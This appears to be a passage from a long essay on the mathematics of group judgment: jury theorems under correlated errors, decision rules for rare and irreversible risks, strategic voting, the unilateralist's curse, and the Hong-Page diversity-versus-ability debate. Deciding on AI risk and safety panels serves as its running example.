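Suppose the shared evidence misleads people 30 percent of the time. Each voter is right 65 percent of the time when the evidence is sound and 35 percent when it is misleading, or 56 percent overall (0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35). A majority vote is right 64 percent of the time with 11 voters and nearly 70 percent with 101. Adding more voters then barely helps, because they all rely on the same evidence. In Condorcet's version, where voters are independent, a majority of 101 voters with the same 56 percent accuracy would be right about 89 percent of the time, and a large electorate would be nearly certain to be right.

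If bad evidence misleads voters only slightly, a larger group can even do worse than a smaller one. Suppose voters are right 49 percent of the time when the evidence is bad, instead of 35 percent. Then 101 voters are right about 83 percent of the time overall, because in a group that small, chance often overcomes such a weak lean towards the wrong answer. A million voters are right only 70 percent of the time. This example doesn't contradict the theorem, because it breaks the rule that high competence must be at least as common as the matching low competence. But it shows that the rule matters, and it's hard to see how anyone could check whether the rule holds for a danger without precedent.

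Education might lower the 30 percent, and so might discussion, if it brings out evidence that most people had missed. Dietrich and Spiekermann already hold discussion fixed as one of the common causes of people's votes, so what matters on their account is whether it makes difficult questions easier. They would therefore disagree with some writers on Condorcet's theorem, who have wanted voters to decide without talking to one another to protect their independence. A safety test by inspectors who don't work for the company could improve a vote on AI risk more than any number of extra voters.

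### When voters copy a leader

In 1989, Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced a simple model that shows how little copying it takes to cancel the benefit of a large electorate. Each voter copies a single opinion leader with probability q and otherwise judges independently, with competence p. The leader might be a politician, a famous scientist or a newspaper.

Suppose the leader is wrong. A voter can then be right only by not copying, so the probability that a given voter is right is (1 − q)p. In a large electorate the majority is wrong once this falls below one half, which happens when

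q > 1 − 1/(2p).

At 55 percent competence, the threshold is about 9 percent. Below it, a large enough electorate gets the right answer whatever the leader thinks. Once voters copy the leader more than 9 percent of the time, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is wrong. It is still right whenever the leader is right, because copying then only adds correct votes, so millions of voters together are exactly as accurate as the leader.

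The change is less abrupt in small groups. If voters copy a mistaken leader 10 percent of the time and are right 55 percent of the time when they judge for themselves, a majority of 1,001 voters still gets the right answer in about 38 percent of cases, while a majority of a million almost never does.

In *Bridging Dependence* (2026), Karge traces a precise threshold of this kind to Spiekermann and Goodin's *Courts of many minds* (2012). Karge's own condition covers any number of options and depends on how much more likely voters are to pick the right option than any other. With two options, it reduces to the formula above. Karge also expresses copying as a correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who are always right or wrong together. If the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two voters is q².

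| Voters' competence | Copying above which a wrong leader prevails | Correlation between two voters at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2.0% | 0.0004 |
| 55% | 9.1% | 0.008 |
| 60% | 16.7% | 0.028 |
| 70% | 28.6% | 0.082 |
| 80% | 37.5% | 0.141 |

The correlations are tiny. In the 55 percent row, learning that one voter was right raises the probability that another was right from 55 percent to about 55.4 percent. Someone who compared pairs of voters would probably conclude that they were independent. If the leader is better than the voters, the correlation can be even lower, because the leader causes fewer shared mistakes. But the threshold doesn't change, so the leader's mistakes still decide the vote.

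Two rival leaders are much less dangerous than one. On a yes-or-no question, leaders who disagree can't both be wrong, and if their followings are equal, the copied votes cancel and the voters who judge for themselves decide. But the followings have to be close in size. Suppose 40 percent of voters copy one of the two leaders and the rest judge for themselves with 55 percent competence. In a large electorate, the wrong answer then wins if its leader's following is larger by more than six percent of all voters, as when the followings are 24 and 16 percent. Prominent scientists disagree in public about AI risk, so a model with two leaders probably fits that debate better than a model with one, and the result then depends on which camp has the larger audience.

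### How many independent voters is an electorate worth?

Correlation makes the share of correct votes less predictable. If c is the average correlation between pairs of equally competent voters, the share varies as much as it would in a group of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent voters. This is the effective number of voters. With an average correlation of 0.01, it is 91 for a group of 1,001, and it can never exceed 100, however many people vote. In general it can't exceed 1/c.

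Blocs are the clearest case of voters sharing errors. Estlund considers 10,000 voters in 20 factions, each with its own leader. If every voter copies their faction's leader, the average correlation between votes is about 0.05 and the effective number of independent voters is 20.

The formula measures how much the result varies, not exactly how often the majority is right. In the earlier example, voters with 55 percent competence copy an equally competent leader. Near the 9.1 percent threshold, a very large electorate of these voters has an effective number of about 121, and 121 independent voters would be right about 87 percent of the time. But the electorate is almost always right just below the threshold and right only 55 percent of the time just above it. Predicting how often a correlated electorate will be right therefore requires knowing why its members agree as well as how much.

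### Does it help to choose when to follow?

Voters in this model copy blindly, without choosing when to do so. Estlund argues that voters can follow a leader and remain independent if they choose well when to follow. His example is a reader who follows the editorials of the *New York Times* seven times out of ten. If readers pick the seven at random, following the paper makes their errors correlated. A reader who can detect the paper's blind spots, or the commercial pressures on it, does better than one who picks at random. Estlund's rule is that following a leader doesn't itself violate independence as long as a voter's competence is at least as high as the rate at which the voter agrees with the leader (assuming that the leader and voters all do at least as well as a coin toss).

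That standard is hard to meet. Suppose the leader is right 70 percent of the time and voters agree with the leader 70 percent of the time. If they chose at random when to agree, they would be right 58 percent of the time, but they need to be right 70 percent of the time to satisfy the rule. When voters meet the standard, following a leader can improve the group's judgment. In one of Estlund's examples, two voters raise their competence from 55 to 60 percent by following a leader who is right 80 percent of the time, and they remain independent of each other. If 101 voters could all do this, the chance that their majority is right would rise from 84 to 98 percent.

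But the examples involve only two voters, and it is doubtful that they extend to a large electorate. In one of them, each voter is right 62.5 percent of the time when the leader is right and 50 percent when the leader is wrong. That alone makes the voters tend to be right together. They are independent overall only because, when the leader is wrong, each is slightly less likely to be right if the other is right. (Estlund describes them as independent in those cases too, but his figures give 47.5 percent where independence would require 50.) A million voters can't all offset each other like this, because if Ann tends to be right when Bob is wrong, and Bob when Carol is wrong, then Ann and Carol tend to be right together. Dietrich and Spiekermann make a related point against Estlund's later work, that influences which cancel exactly are logically possible but exceedingly rare, especially with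 many voters.

A simpler form of Estlund's idea still holds, in which a large electorate can do without strict independence as long as its voters are right more often than not *when the leader is wrong*. Blind copiers below the threshold satisfy this condition, and so would voters who often follow a leader but can tell when to stop. The second kind may be rare on AI risk, because voters would need much of a leading expert's knowledge to tell when the expert was mistaken about future models.

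### When the correlation fades

Correlated voters can still be reliable if the correlation becomes weak enough as the group grows. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right if the average correlation is small enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2016) extends this to questions with many possible answers and to a large class of voting rules. Each voter's judgment must on average point to the truth, and the average correlation between voters' errors must shrink towards zero as the population grows. Individual errors must also not grow too large, which they can't do in a yes-or-no vote. The formula for the effective number explains why this works for a yes-or-no question. If c shrinks to zero, the effective number grows without limit and the law of large numbers applies again.

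The condition allows friends, relatives and colleagues to share each other's mistakes, as long as the average number of such ties per person grows more slowly than the population. Many real social networks contain a few people with an enormous number of connections, and Pivato shows that even these networks usually satisfy the condition. Discussion is also harmless if nobody has too much influence in it. The condition fails if every two people have the same fixed chance of sharing errors however large the society is, because the average number of ties then grows as fast as the population.

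The jury theorem's conclusion also fails under some kinds of contagion between voters. One model treats voters' opinions like balls drawn from an urn, where each ball goes back with another of the same colour, making that colour more likely in later draws. Ladha and Sven Berg showed that a large group in this model is more reliable than one person but never approaches certainty.

Suppose each voter has probability q of copying one of k equally popular news sources on AI risk, and the sources are independent of one another and as competent as the voters. Two voters picked at random both copy the same source with probability q²/k, so the average correlation between votes is about q²/k. With q fixed, this shrinks to zero, as Pivato's condition requires, only if the number of independent sources keeps growing with the population.

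For AI that seems unlikely. A country with ten times as many people may have ten times as many newspapers and podcasts, but it doesn't have ten times as many companies building the most capable models, or as many people who have tested them. A hundred outlets that rewrite the same press release count as one source. Conversations between neighbours would pass Pivato's test, but a report that everybody reads would fail it, because it connects every voter with every other. Voters who avoid the news may also share a mistake, because they all extrapolate from the same history, in which no technology has yet killed most of humanity.

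The public could fail the condition and still be right. In the single-leader model, the condition fails because the correlation stays at q² however many people vote, yet a large electorate is still right below the threshold. The result depends on whether voters' own judgment is good enough to outweigh the errors they share. That depends on their competence on this particular question, which can't be derived from Ladha's theorem or Pivato's. The theorems also leave out how rare the danger is and how much worse one error may be than the other.

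### Experts face the same arithmetic

The forecasters Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, who were wrong together in 2007, were professional economists. A panel of 25 experts whose errors have an average correlation of 0.2 is equivalent to about four independent experts, and a panel of a thousand with the same average correlation is equivalent to only about five. The correlation may well be that high among experts with similar training, but it would have to be measured.

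Experts have one clear advantage in these models, which is that more competent people can withstand more copying. As the table shows, a panel with 70 percent competence can ignore a mistaken leader whom an electorate with 55 percent competence would follow. But this doesn't help if the experts also copy more, which they might in a small field with a few famous names. When the problem is shared evidence, the comparison depends on how often each group's evidence misleads it. If safety tests mislead the public 30 percent of the time and specialists 20 percent, a large panel of specialists is right 80 percent of the time and the electorate 70 percent. If the same tests mislead both groups, the specialists have no advantage.

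Shared errors also undermine Mulligan's scheme for weighting votes. In his medical example, the specialist's vote weighed 1.10 and each of the four interns' votes 0.41, on the assumption that their errors were independent. If the interns instead had the same teacher and always agreed, their combined weight of 1.62 would always override the specialist's vote. The patient would then survive 60 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if he listened to the specialist alone. An epistocracy that gave extra votes to a large group of similarly trained people could make the same mistake, even if it had measured each person's competence perfectly.

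A further problem with selecting people by their average competence is that giving votes to people who are better on average can make the group's decision worse, as Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) prove in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*. They study a system in which people can hand their votes to somebody else before a public report comes out that may be sound or misleading.

Suppose ordinary voters are right 60 percent of the time whether the report is sound or misleading, so a large electorate is practically always right. Experts are right 95 percent of the time when the report is sound but 45 percent when it is misleading, perhaps because they rely on it more heavily. If both kinds of report are equally common, the experts average 70 percent, and they would do better on a competence test. But a large body of them is right only when the report is sound, which is half the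 time.

The safest remedy Gilbert and colleagues propose is to give votes only to people who do better both when the public evidence is right and when it is wrong. An epistocrat choosing who votes on AI risk would therefore need to know how prospective voters perform when the evidence is wrong, and an exam on established facts can't measure that.

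## The mathematics of voting on rare and irreversible events

If a kind of disaster happens in one year out of a hundred, a voter who predicts "no disaster" every year is right 99 percent of the time and never detects one. Majority rule therefore works only if voters are right more than half the time both when a disaster is coming and when none is. Suppose voters are right 30 percent of the time in the first case and 90 percent in the second. Their average is 60 percent, but the majority in a large electorate will miss nearly every disaster. *Is Diversity in Capabilities Desirable When Adding Decision Makers?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2016) cites a proof that when competence differs between the two cases in this way, larger groups usually do worse, even if the average is above one half.

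These voters still know something, because they raise the alarm three times as often when the danger is real. If the country took precautions whenever more than a fifth of voters wanted them, a large and independent electorate would almost always be right, whether or not the danger was real. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, therefore assume only that people's opinions aren't negatively correlated with the truth, whereas simple majority rule needs the stricter condition.

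### Starting from a low probability

The jury theorem gives the chance that a majority votes for the right answer. A government looking at a vote's result needs to know the chance that the answer is right, given that a majority voted for it. For rare events, these two probabilities can be very different. In the earlier example of 101 independent voters with 55 percent competence, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. In 10,000 votes on a danger that is real 1 percent of the time, the majority will detect about 84 of the 100 disasters. But it will also raise about 1,580 false alarms in the other 9,900 cases, so only about one alarm in twenty is correct. Grofman, Owen and Feld list even prior odds among the assumptions of the standard theorem, and a rare disaster violates that assumption.

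List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives the probability that a disaster is coming from three numbers:

r pᵐ / (r pᵐ + (1 − r)(1 − p)ᵐ).

Here r is the prior probability of disaster, p is the probability that a voter is right, which is the same whether or not the danger is real, and m is the number of votes for "disaster" minus the number against. If p is 55 percent, each vote for "disaster" multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. Opposite votes cancel, so only the margin matters. If the prior is 1 percent, the odds start at 1 to 99, and a margin of 23 votes makes disaster slightly more likely than not. The margin would have to be 115 if voters were right only 51 percent of the time, but 5 would be enough if they were right 75 percent of the time.

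Oddly, the formula treats a vote of 507 to 493 as stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0. If the initial probability of disaster is 1 percent and each voter has a 55 percent chance of being right, the unanimous twelve raise the probability to 10 percent and the divided thousand raise it to 14 percent. Most people would reasonably doubt this, because a thousand independent voters of this competence would normally split about 550 to 450 in one direction or the other. A much closer result would suggest that they were less competent or less independent than the formula assumes.

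The formula also assumes that each vote reports the voter's own evidence. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent, and then sees a warning sign that is right 55 percent of the time, should raise that estimate to only 1.2 percent. If the question on the ballot is whether a disaster is likely, this person will honestly answer no, and so will everyone else, whatever they have seen. Voters would instead have to report which way their own evidence points, leaving aside how rare such disasters are, and few could separate the two.

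People could also report probabilities instead of voting. Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, shows how to combine such reports if everyone starts from the same prior, is well calibrated and has independent evidence. Suppose three people start at 1 percent and each arrives at 3 percent. Each person's evidence roughly triples the odds, so together their evidence supports a probability of about 22 percent. But if all three relied on the same report, the right answer is still 3 percent. Dietrich calls the independence assumption "quite radical" and says it limits the practical use of his results.

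### When one error is worse than the other

A government doesn't have to think a disaster likely before preparing for it. Taking precautions has the better expected result when

odds of disaster > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed catastrophe.

A false alarm does harm by prompting unnecessary precautions. The harm from missing a catastrophe is only the harm that precautions would have prevented, which is less than the disaster's total harm if they might not have worked.

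Suppose a missed catastrophe is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the prior probability of catastrophe is still 1 percent, and voters are independent and right 55 percent of the time. Precautions are then the right choice unless the votes against them outnumber the votes for them by at least 12. This means two votes for precautions are enough on a panel of 15, while an electorate of 1,001 needs 495, which is almost the same as majority rule.

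*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) gives the general rule. It adds up the votes, using the same weights ln(p/(1 − p)) as Mulligan, then adds the logarithm of the prior odds and the logarithm of the cost ratio. The prior and the stakes therefore count as extra votes. In the example, the low prior is worth about 23 votes against precautions and the high stakes about 34 votes for them, so precautions start with a lead of between 11 and 12 votes.

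The table gives the number of votes that precautions need at different cost ratios, with the same prior and the same competence.

| Cost of a missed catastrophe, relative to a false alarm | 15 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | not even 15 suffice | 62 | 512 |
| 10 times | 14 | 57 | 507 |
| 100 times | 8 | 51 | 501 |
| 1,000 times | 2 | 45 | 495 |
| 10,000 times | none needed | 40 | 490 |

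At a ratio of about 100, the stakes cancel the low prior and a simple majority is best. In two of the table's cells for 15 voters, the votes can't change the decision. Nitzan and Paroush prove that the decision-maker should ignore the voters when the prior and the stakes together outweigh a unanimous vote. At a ratio of 1,000, they outweigh a unanimous vote by any panel with fewer than 12 members.

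Even when a decision rule takes a small panel's votes into account, they may barely affect the decision. When there is no danger, 15 independent voters with 55 percent competence will still produce at least two votes for precautions 99.8 percent of the time. The rule of two out of 15 therefore leads to precautions in nearly every case, and its expected cost is almost the same as that of taking precautions without consulting the panel. Majority rule on the same panel would have nearly four times the expected cost because it would miss about a third of the disasters.

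A more accurate panel would help more. If the 15 members were independent experts, each right 75 percent of the time, precautions would require at least seven votes, and consulting the panel would cut the expected loss by about 90 percent compared with always taking precautions. This supports the epistocrat's view that competence is very valuable, provided that someone can identify experts this accurate about a danger without precedent.

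These calculations depend on the number of independent judgments, which may be much smaller than the number of voters. If 1,001 voters belong to 15 equal blocs, each bloc copies its own leader, and each leader independently has a 55 percent chance of being right, then the votes of two blocs (about 133) should be enough to bring in precautions. Allowing a minority to block a dangerous project can therefore be the best rule on purely epistemic grounds, even in a large electorate.

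Writing that share into a constitution would be a mistake, because the right share depends on how many independent judgments the votes contain, and that number can change from one issue to the next. List shows that rules requiring a fixed proportion of votes can fail badly in large groups. Suppose precautions need a two-thirds majority. When the danger is real, about 55 percent of independent voters will vote for them, so a large electorate will miss almost every catastrophe. If 13 percent of voters could force precautions, a large electorate would adopt them almost every time there was no danger, because about 45 percent would still vote for them.

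The probability of disaster implied by a vote also depends on whether voters are better at recognising danger or safety. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) includes this difference in a more general version of the optimal rule. List finds that when the two abilities differ, the margin alone no longer determines the probability of disaster. If voters recognise safety more easily than danger, as people who have never seen a catastrophe might, a given margin for "disaster" is stronger evidence in a large group than in a small one.

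### Strategic voting under unanimity

The results so far assume that voters report what their evidence suggests. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that jurors who consider when their votes matter may vote against their own evidence, and that requiring unanimity can then increase the chance of convicting an innocent defendant, the error it is supposed to prevent.

If a safety panel of 12 must vote unanimously to approve a new AI model, a member's vote changes the result only when the other 11 all vote to approve. A member who has seen a warning sign may reason that if 11 colleagues think the model is safe, the warning is probably wrong, and that otherwise their own vote doesn't matter. So the member votes to approve. But the other members can reason the same way, and then their approval is weak evidence of safety.

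In the simplest case, a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone sees evidence, the two errors are equally bad, and each member's evidence is right 55 percent of the time. In equilibrium, where no member could do better by voting differently, members who have seen a warning sign still vote to approve about 83 percent of the time. The panel approves a dangerous model 31 percent of the time, compared with less than one time in 10,000 if everybody voted according to their evidence. It also blocks a safe model 61 percent of the time. Making the panel larger slightly raises the chance of approving a dangerous model, to about 33 percent.

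Unanimity is sometimes the best rule, as it is for a panel of 12 when the prior is 1 percent and a missed catastrophe is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm. A member who has seen a warning sign then has no reason to hide it, because one warning and 11 reassurances still justify blocking the model. In general, when voters are equally competent and want the same thing, it is rational for them to report their evidence under the best quota. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that the best quota is the same for strategic and naive voters, even if voters differ in competence, so the rule's designer doesn't need to know which kind will use it.

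Unanimity also works poorly in large groups when voters' evidence is more than a simple yes or no. In *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, Duggan and Martinelli (1998) let the strength of each juror's evidence vary continuously and prove that, as the jury grows, errors disappear under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes to convict, except unanimity. This result differs from List's finding about fixed proportions because List's jurors always vote according to their evidence, while strategic jurors adjust their votes to the rule.

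Talking before the vote can remove the problem. Duggan and Martinelli note that in the yes-or-no model, a single straw vote lets jurors share everything they know. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) identifies conditions under which communication or the possibility of a mistrial makes sincere voting rational and unanimity the best rule. Much of this work assumes that members want the same outcome, but on a real safety panel, a member who hoped to work for the developer might misreport the evidence in the straw vote too.

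Strategic voting of this kind is more plausible on a small panel than in a referendum, because few people in an electorate of millions work out how the others would have to vote for their own vote to matter.

### Voters who can't settle on a probability

All these calculations need a prior, and many people would refuse to give one for a disaster that has never happened. They might say only that the probability is between one in 10,000 and one in ten. Economists call such beliefs ambiguous. A cautious person with ambiguous beliefs may judge each option by its worst expected result across that range.

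*Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* (Ryan, 2019) describes an earlier result by Ellis about majority votes among people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the two errors are equally bad, and each voter's range still includes probabilities on both sides of one half after they see the evidence, there is an equilibrium in which everyone votes at random. Either vote could turn out badly, while a coin toss guarantees an even chance of being right whichever answer is true. The votes then contain no information, however many people take part. If the evidence is strong enough that voters who have seen different things have ranges that don't overlap, large groups can again become almost certain to be right.

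When one error is worse than the other, the critical probability is no longer one half. If missing a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as taking a needless precaution, precautions become worthwhile at a probability of about one in 1,000, well inside the range from one in 10,000 to one in ten. Weak evidence would hardly move that range. Ryan finds that uninformative equilibria can also exist under unanimity when the two errors are not equally bad, and that requiring unanimity still leaves a substantial chance of convicting the innocent. Real voters may not toss coins, but those who can't tell whether the probability is above or below the threshold have little to base their votes on.

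### The value of waiting

The models above also treat the vote as final. In practice a government can often wait, learn more and decide later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this choice for natural environments that development would permanently change. If people may later learn how valuable a wilderness is, preserving it has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, because people can still develop it later but cannot restore it once it is gone.

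Suppose a technology has a 99 percent chance of being safe, and releasing it brings a benefit of 20 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it isn't. Releasing it now has an expected value of 9.8, so a government that had to choose today should allow it. Now suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 19 but reveal for certain whether the technology is safe. Waiting then has an expected value of 18.8, because the government would release the technology only if it were safe. If the government learned nothing during the year, waiting and then releasing would have an expected value of only 8.8.

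Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is doubtful for AI. Researchers can study existing models during a pause, but some dangers may become visible only in more capable models, which nobody could build under a strict pause. A pause is easier to justify if somebody can say what they expect to learn from it. A vote between "go ahead" and "stop" also leaves out a third option, building the next model in a closed laboratory and testing it there.

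### When one optimist is enough

Majority rule averages out people's mistakes only if the minority has to accept the result. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which any member of a group can take an action alone. The members all want what is best for everyone, but their estimates of the action's value contain random errors. Whether anyone acts then depends on the highest estimate, which tends to become more exaggerated as the group grows.

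In the model used by Bostrom and colleagues, each person estimates an action's value with an error whose standard deviation is 1. If the true value is −1, a single person will mistakenly think the action worthwhile about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 percent with four people who judge independently, and 97 percent with 20, the number of countries in their example of cooling the planet with sulphate aerosols. This happens even though no one in the model is selfish or biased towards action. Their historical example is Thomas Austin, who imported European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so, but only one person had to think that a few rabbits would do little harm.

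The same thing can happen if several companies can build a dangerous AI model, because the most optimistic company decides for everybody. Even a well-informed electorate with the best possible quota can't prevent this unless its decision binds every company, including those abroad.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should act alone less often than their own judgment suggests. They could share their evidence, or act only if they estimate the action's value to be well above zero. In a version of the model where that value is equally likely to be positive or negative, the best threshold for the estimate is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

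The problem also exists in reverse, when any member of a group can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues mention this kind of veto in the United Nations Security Council. The panel on which two of 15 members can force precautions has nearly the same weakness. Its false alarms are acceptable only under the assumption in that example that a missed catastrophe is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm.

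Acting alone is sometimes right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not bear out their principle. An engineer who publishes a warning that every colleague wants to keep quiet is also acting alone. If the colleagues are all wrong for the same reason, perhaps because they trust the same test, conforming would suppress the group's only independent judgment.

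### Who sets the cost ratio

The most serious objection to rules that favour precautions is that delay can also do great and permanent harm. If a patient dies waiting for a medicine that AI would have helped discover, ending the pause can't help them. The OECD notes in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis that both the costs and the benefits of a policy can be irreversible. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for caution on both sides, and it favours delay only if the losses from going ahead are larger or harder to undo.

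The cost ratio has to reflect both the harm precautions would prevent and the harm they would cause, and reasonable people can arrive at very different figures. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, and precautions would certainly prevent it but would cause one million deaths by delaying medicines. The ratio is then about 800, and precautions need three votes on the panel of 15. If the precautions would prevent only one such catastrophe in ten, the ratio falls to about 80 and they need nine votes. Someone who also counts all the people who would never be born if humanity died out could arrive at a ratio so high that precautions would need no votes.

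On a small panel, whoever sets the ratio therefore largely decides the result, regardless of what the members know. With 1,001 independent voters, the same change in the ratio would raise the number of votes required only from 496 to 502. But if the voters rely on the same few sources, the electorate may contain no more independent judgments than the panel, and the ratio would then matter just as much.

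Dietrich shows that a group that can't agree on priors or costs can still agree on a weaker principle, that if one set of votes justifies precautions, so does any set that implies a higher probability of danger. This principle doesn't set the threshold for taking precautions. The group could vote on the cost ratio, but people who disagree about how to weigh today's patients against future generations may not be making a mistake that a larger electorate would correct.

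## Models of diversity and ability in group problem solving

Before a group can vote on options, someone has to think of them. A varied group may be better at this, because people who think differently try different things. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled teams that search for a solution together and found that a team picked at random can beat a team of the best individuals. "Diversity" here means different ways of searching, not the statistical independence that the jury theorems require.

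Their simulation uses a ring of 2,000 points with random heights between 1 and 100. Each point is a possible solution, and its height is the solution's quality. A solver is a list of three different jumps, each between 1 and 12 points long, so there are 1,320 possible solvers. *Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a solver with the jumps 3, 8 and 2 that starts at point 1,987. The point 3 steps ahead is lower, so the solver stays put. The point 8 steps ahead, 1,995, is higher, so it moves there. None of its jumps from there reaches a higher point, so it stops at a height of 82.

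A solver's ability is the average height it reaches from all 2,000 starting points. Teams work as a relay. Each member starts where the last one got stuck, and the team stops when no member can find a higher point. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation on 1,000 rings in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. Teams of the nine best solvers reached an average height of 92.5, and teams of nine random solvers reached 94.8. The gap is small, but the random team won 97.6 percent of the time. The best solvers lose because they are too alike. In one run, the nine best had only five different jumps among them, and all nine had the jumps 4 and 12, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

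### The theorem in miniature

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. Its main assumptions are:

- all solvers agree on how good each solution is, and none ever moves to a worse one;
- no solver finds the best solution from every starting point;
- for every solution except the best, at least one solver can improve on it;
- one solver has a higher average than any other.

Solvers are drawn at random, and the same solver can be drawn any number of times. With probability one, there is then some team size and some larger pool for which a random team outperforms a team of the same size made up of the best solvers in the pool.

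*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four possible solutions and three solvers. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting point.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

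Solver 1 is the best individual, but from a it gets only as far as b. Any number of copies of solver 1 would get stuck there too. Solvers 1 and 2 together go from a to b to c to d, and they also reach d from every other start.

Solvers 2 and 3 have the same average, but solver 3 would add nothing to solver 1, because solver 1 can already make every move that solver 3 can. This illustrates the sound idea behind the theorem, that people's individual scores don't show how much they would add to a team.

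The rest of the proof is about sampling. If the three solvers are equally likely to be drawn, a random team of ten contains both solver 1 and solver 2 about 97 percent of the time, and a much larger team practically always does. The ten best solvers in a huge pool are all copies of solver 1, so together they do no better than one of them alone.

Romaniega says that a random team without solver 1 can't outperform solver 1, but that is wrong if teams are scored the same way as individuals. Solvers 2 and 3 together end at c from any of the three lower starts, so they average 13/16, above solver 1's 12/16, although they reach d only when they start there.

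### Landemore's argument for including everyone

Landemore uses this result in *Democratic Reason* (2013) and later work to argue that democracy is wiser than rule by the knowledgeable. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a group of reasonably competent people faces a hard problem, it matters more that they think differently than that each of them is very able.
2. Nobody can predict which problems a country will face, so nobody knows in advance which ways of thinking it will need.
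3. The cheapest way to get a varied group is therefore to include everyone, or a random sample where there are too many people to deliberate together.
4. Deliberation in such a group brings up better proposals and filters out bad ones.
5. Deliberation takes time and rarely ends in unanimity, so a majority vote settles what remains.

The Hong-Page result supports only the first and fourth steps. For the vote, Landemore relies on other results, including Condorcet's theorem, so correlated errors can undermine that step. She uses the argument as a standard for judging existing democracies, without claiming that they meet it, and concludes that they should be more inclusive and replace elected representatives with randomly selected ones.

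The second step is more convincing for a parliament, which has to deal with whatever comes up, than for a body with a single known task. Holman and colleagues explain that Landemore thinks it unwise to give extra seats to people with particular ways of thinking, because political questions are unpredictable. But a country that sets up an assembly on AI already knows some of the expertise the assembly will need, such as experience in testing models.

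### Is the theorem trivial?

The best-known attack is the mathematician Abigail Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), which showed that the theorem was false as published because it allowed two solutions to be equally good. One solver might then move the team from one of these solutions to the other, and another solver might move it back, so that the team never reached the best solution. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson considers the repaired version trivial because it compares a whole group that is assumed always to succeed with its best member, who is assumed sometimes to fail.

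She illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty solvers drawn at random from the six will very probably beat the best fifty of 10,000 drawn from the same six, because the best fifty are all copies of one solver. But an employer can't hire fifty people from six applicants, and people don't behave like copies of an algorithm. Ten copies set to paint a house would all paint the same wall, while ten people would divide up the walls.

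Grim and colleagues reply that the simulation is the main evidence and the theorem only a supplement. The simulation's nine best solvers are all different, and they still lose. According to Grim and colleagues, Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that most of Thompson's criticisms do little to undermine political theorists' use of the result. These replies are enough to defend the claim that diversity *can* beat ability, but they don't justify Page's remark, quoted by Thompson, that the claim is as true as 1 + 1 = 2, because a simulation gives that kind of certainty only about its own settings.

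Thompson also reran the simulation and found that teams with the highest possible diversity score did worse than a typical random team. She concluded that randomness, not diversity, explained the random teams' success. Daniel Singer disputed this in *Diversity, not randomness, trumps ability* (2019), and he seems to be right. The diversity score counts the positions where two solvers' lists differ, so it treats the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same three jumps. A team's success depends instead on how many different jumps it has altogether. When Grim and colleagues built teams to cover as many jumps as possible, those teams clearly beat the random ones.

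### Luck, skill and the size of the team

A more serious criticism is that the best solvers in the simulation aren't experts. The heights on the ring are random, so a solver that does well on one ring was just lucky, and will probably do no better than others on the next. Holman and colleagues found that solvers' results on one half of a ring explained only about 1 percent of the variation in their results on the other half. They compare the best solvers to wine judges studied by Robert Hodgson. The judges who scored consistently one year were no more consistent than the others the next.

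To allow for real expertise, Grim, Holman and their co-authors smoothed the ring by giving random heights to only some of the points and joining these with straight slopes. Skill then carries over from one part of the ring to another. With random heights about two points apart, solvers' results on one half explain more than 85 percent of the variation in their results on the other half. Nearly all the best solvers now have a jump of 1, for climbing a slope, and as the slopes get longer, nearly all of them also have a jump of 12, for crossing a valley. Once the random heights are more than about four points apart, the team of best solvers narrowly beats the random team, scoring 0.760 to 0.756 at a spacing of about six.

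Other changes favour random teams again, such as letting solvers make longer jumps, enlarging the team, or having all the members search at once and move to the best point anyone has found. Mixed teams are often best. Holman and colleagues found that a random team with one expert added did at least as well as a random team at every level of smoothness. On smoother rings, the best relay teams consisted mostly of experts, with one or two random members.

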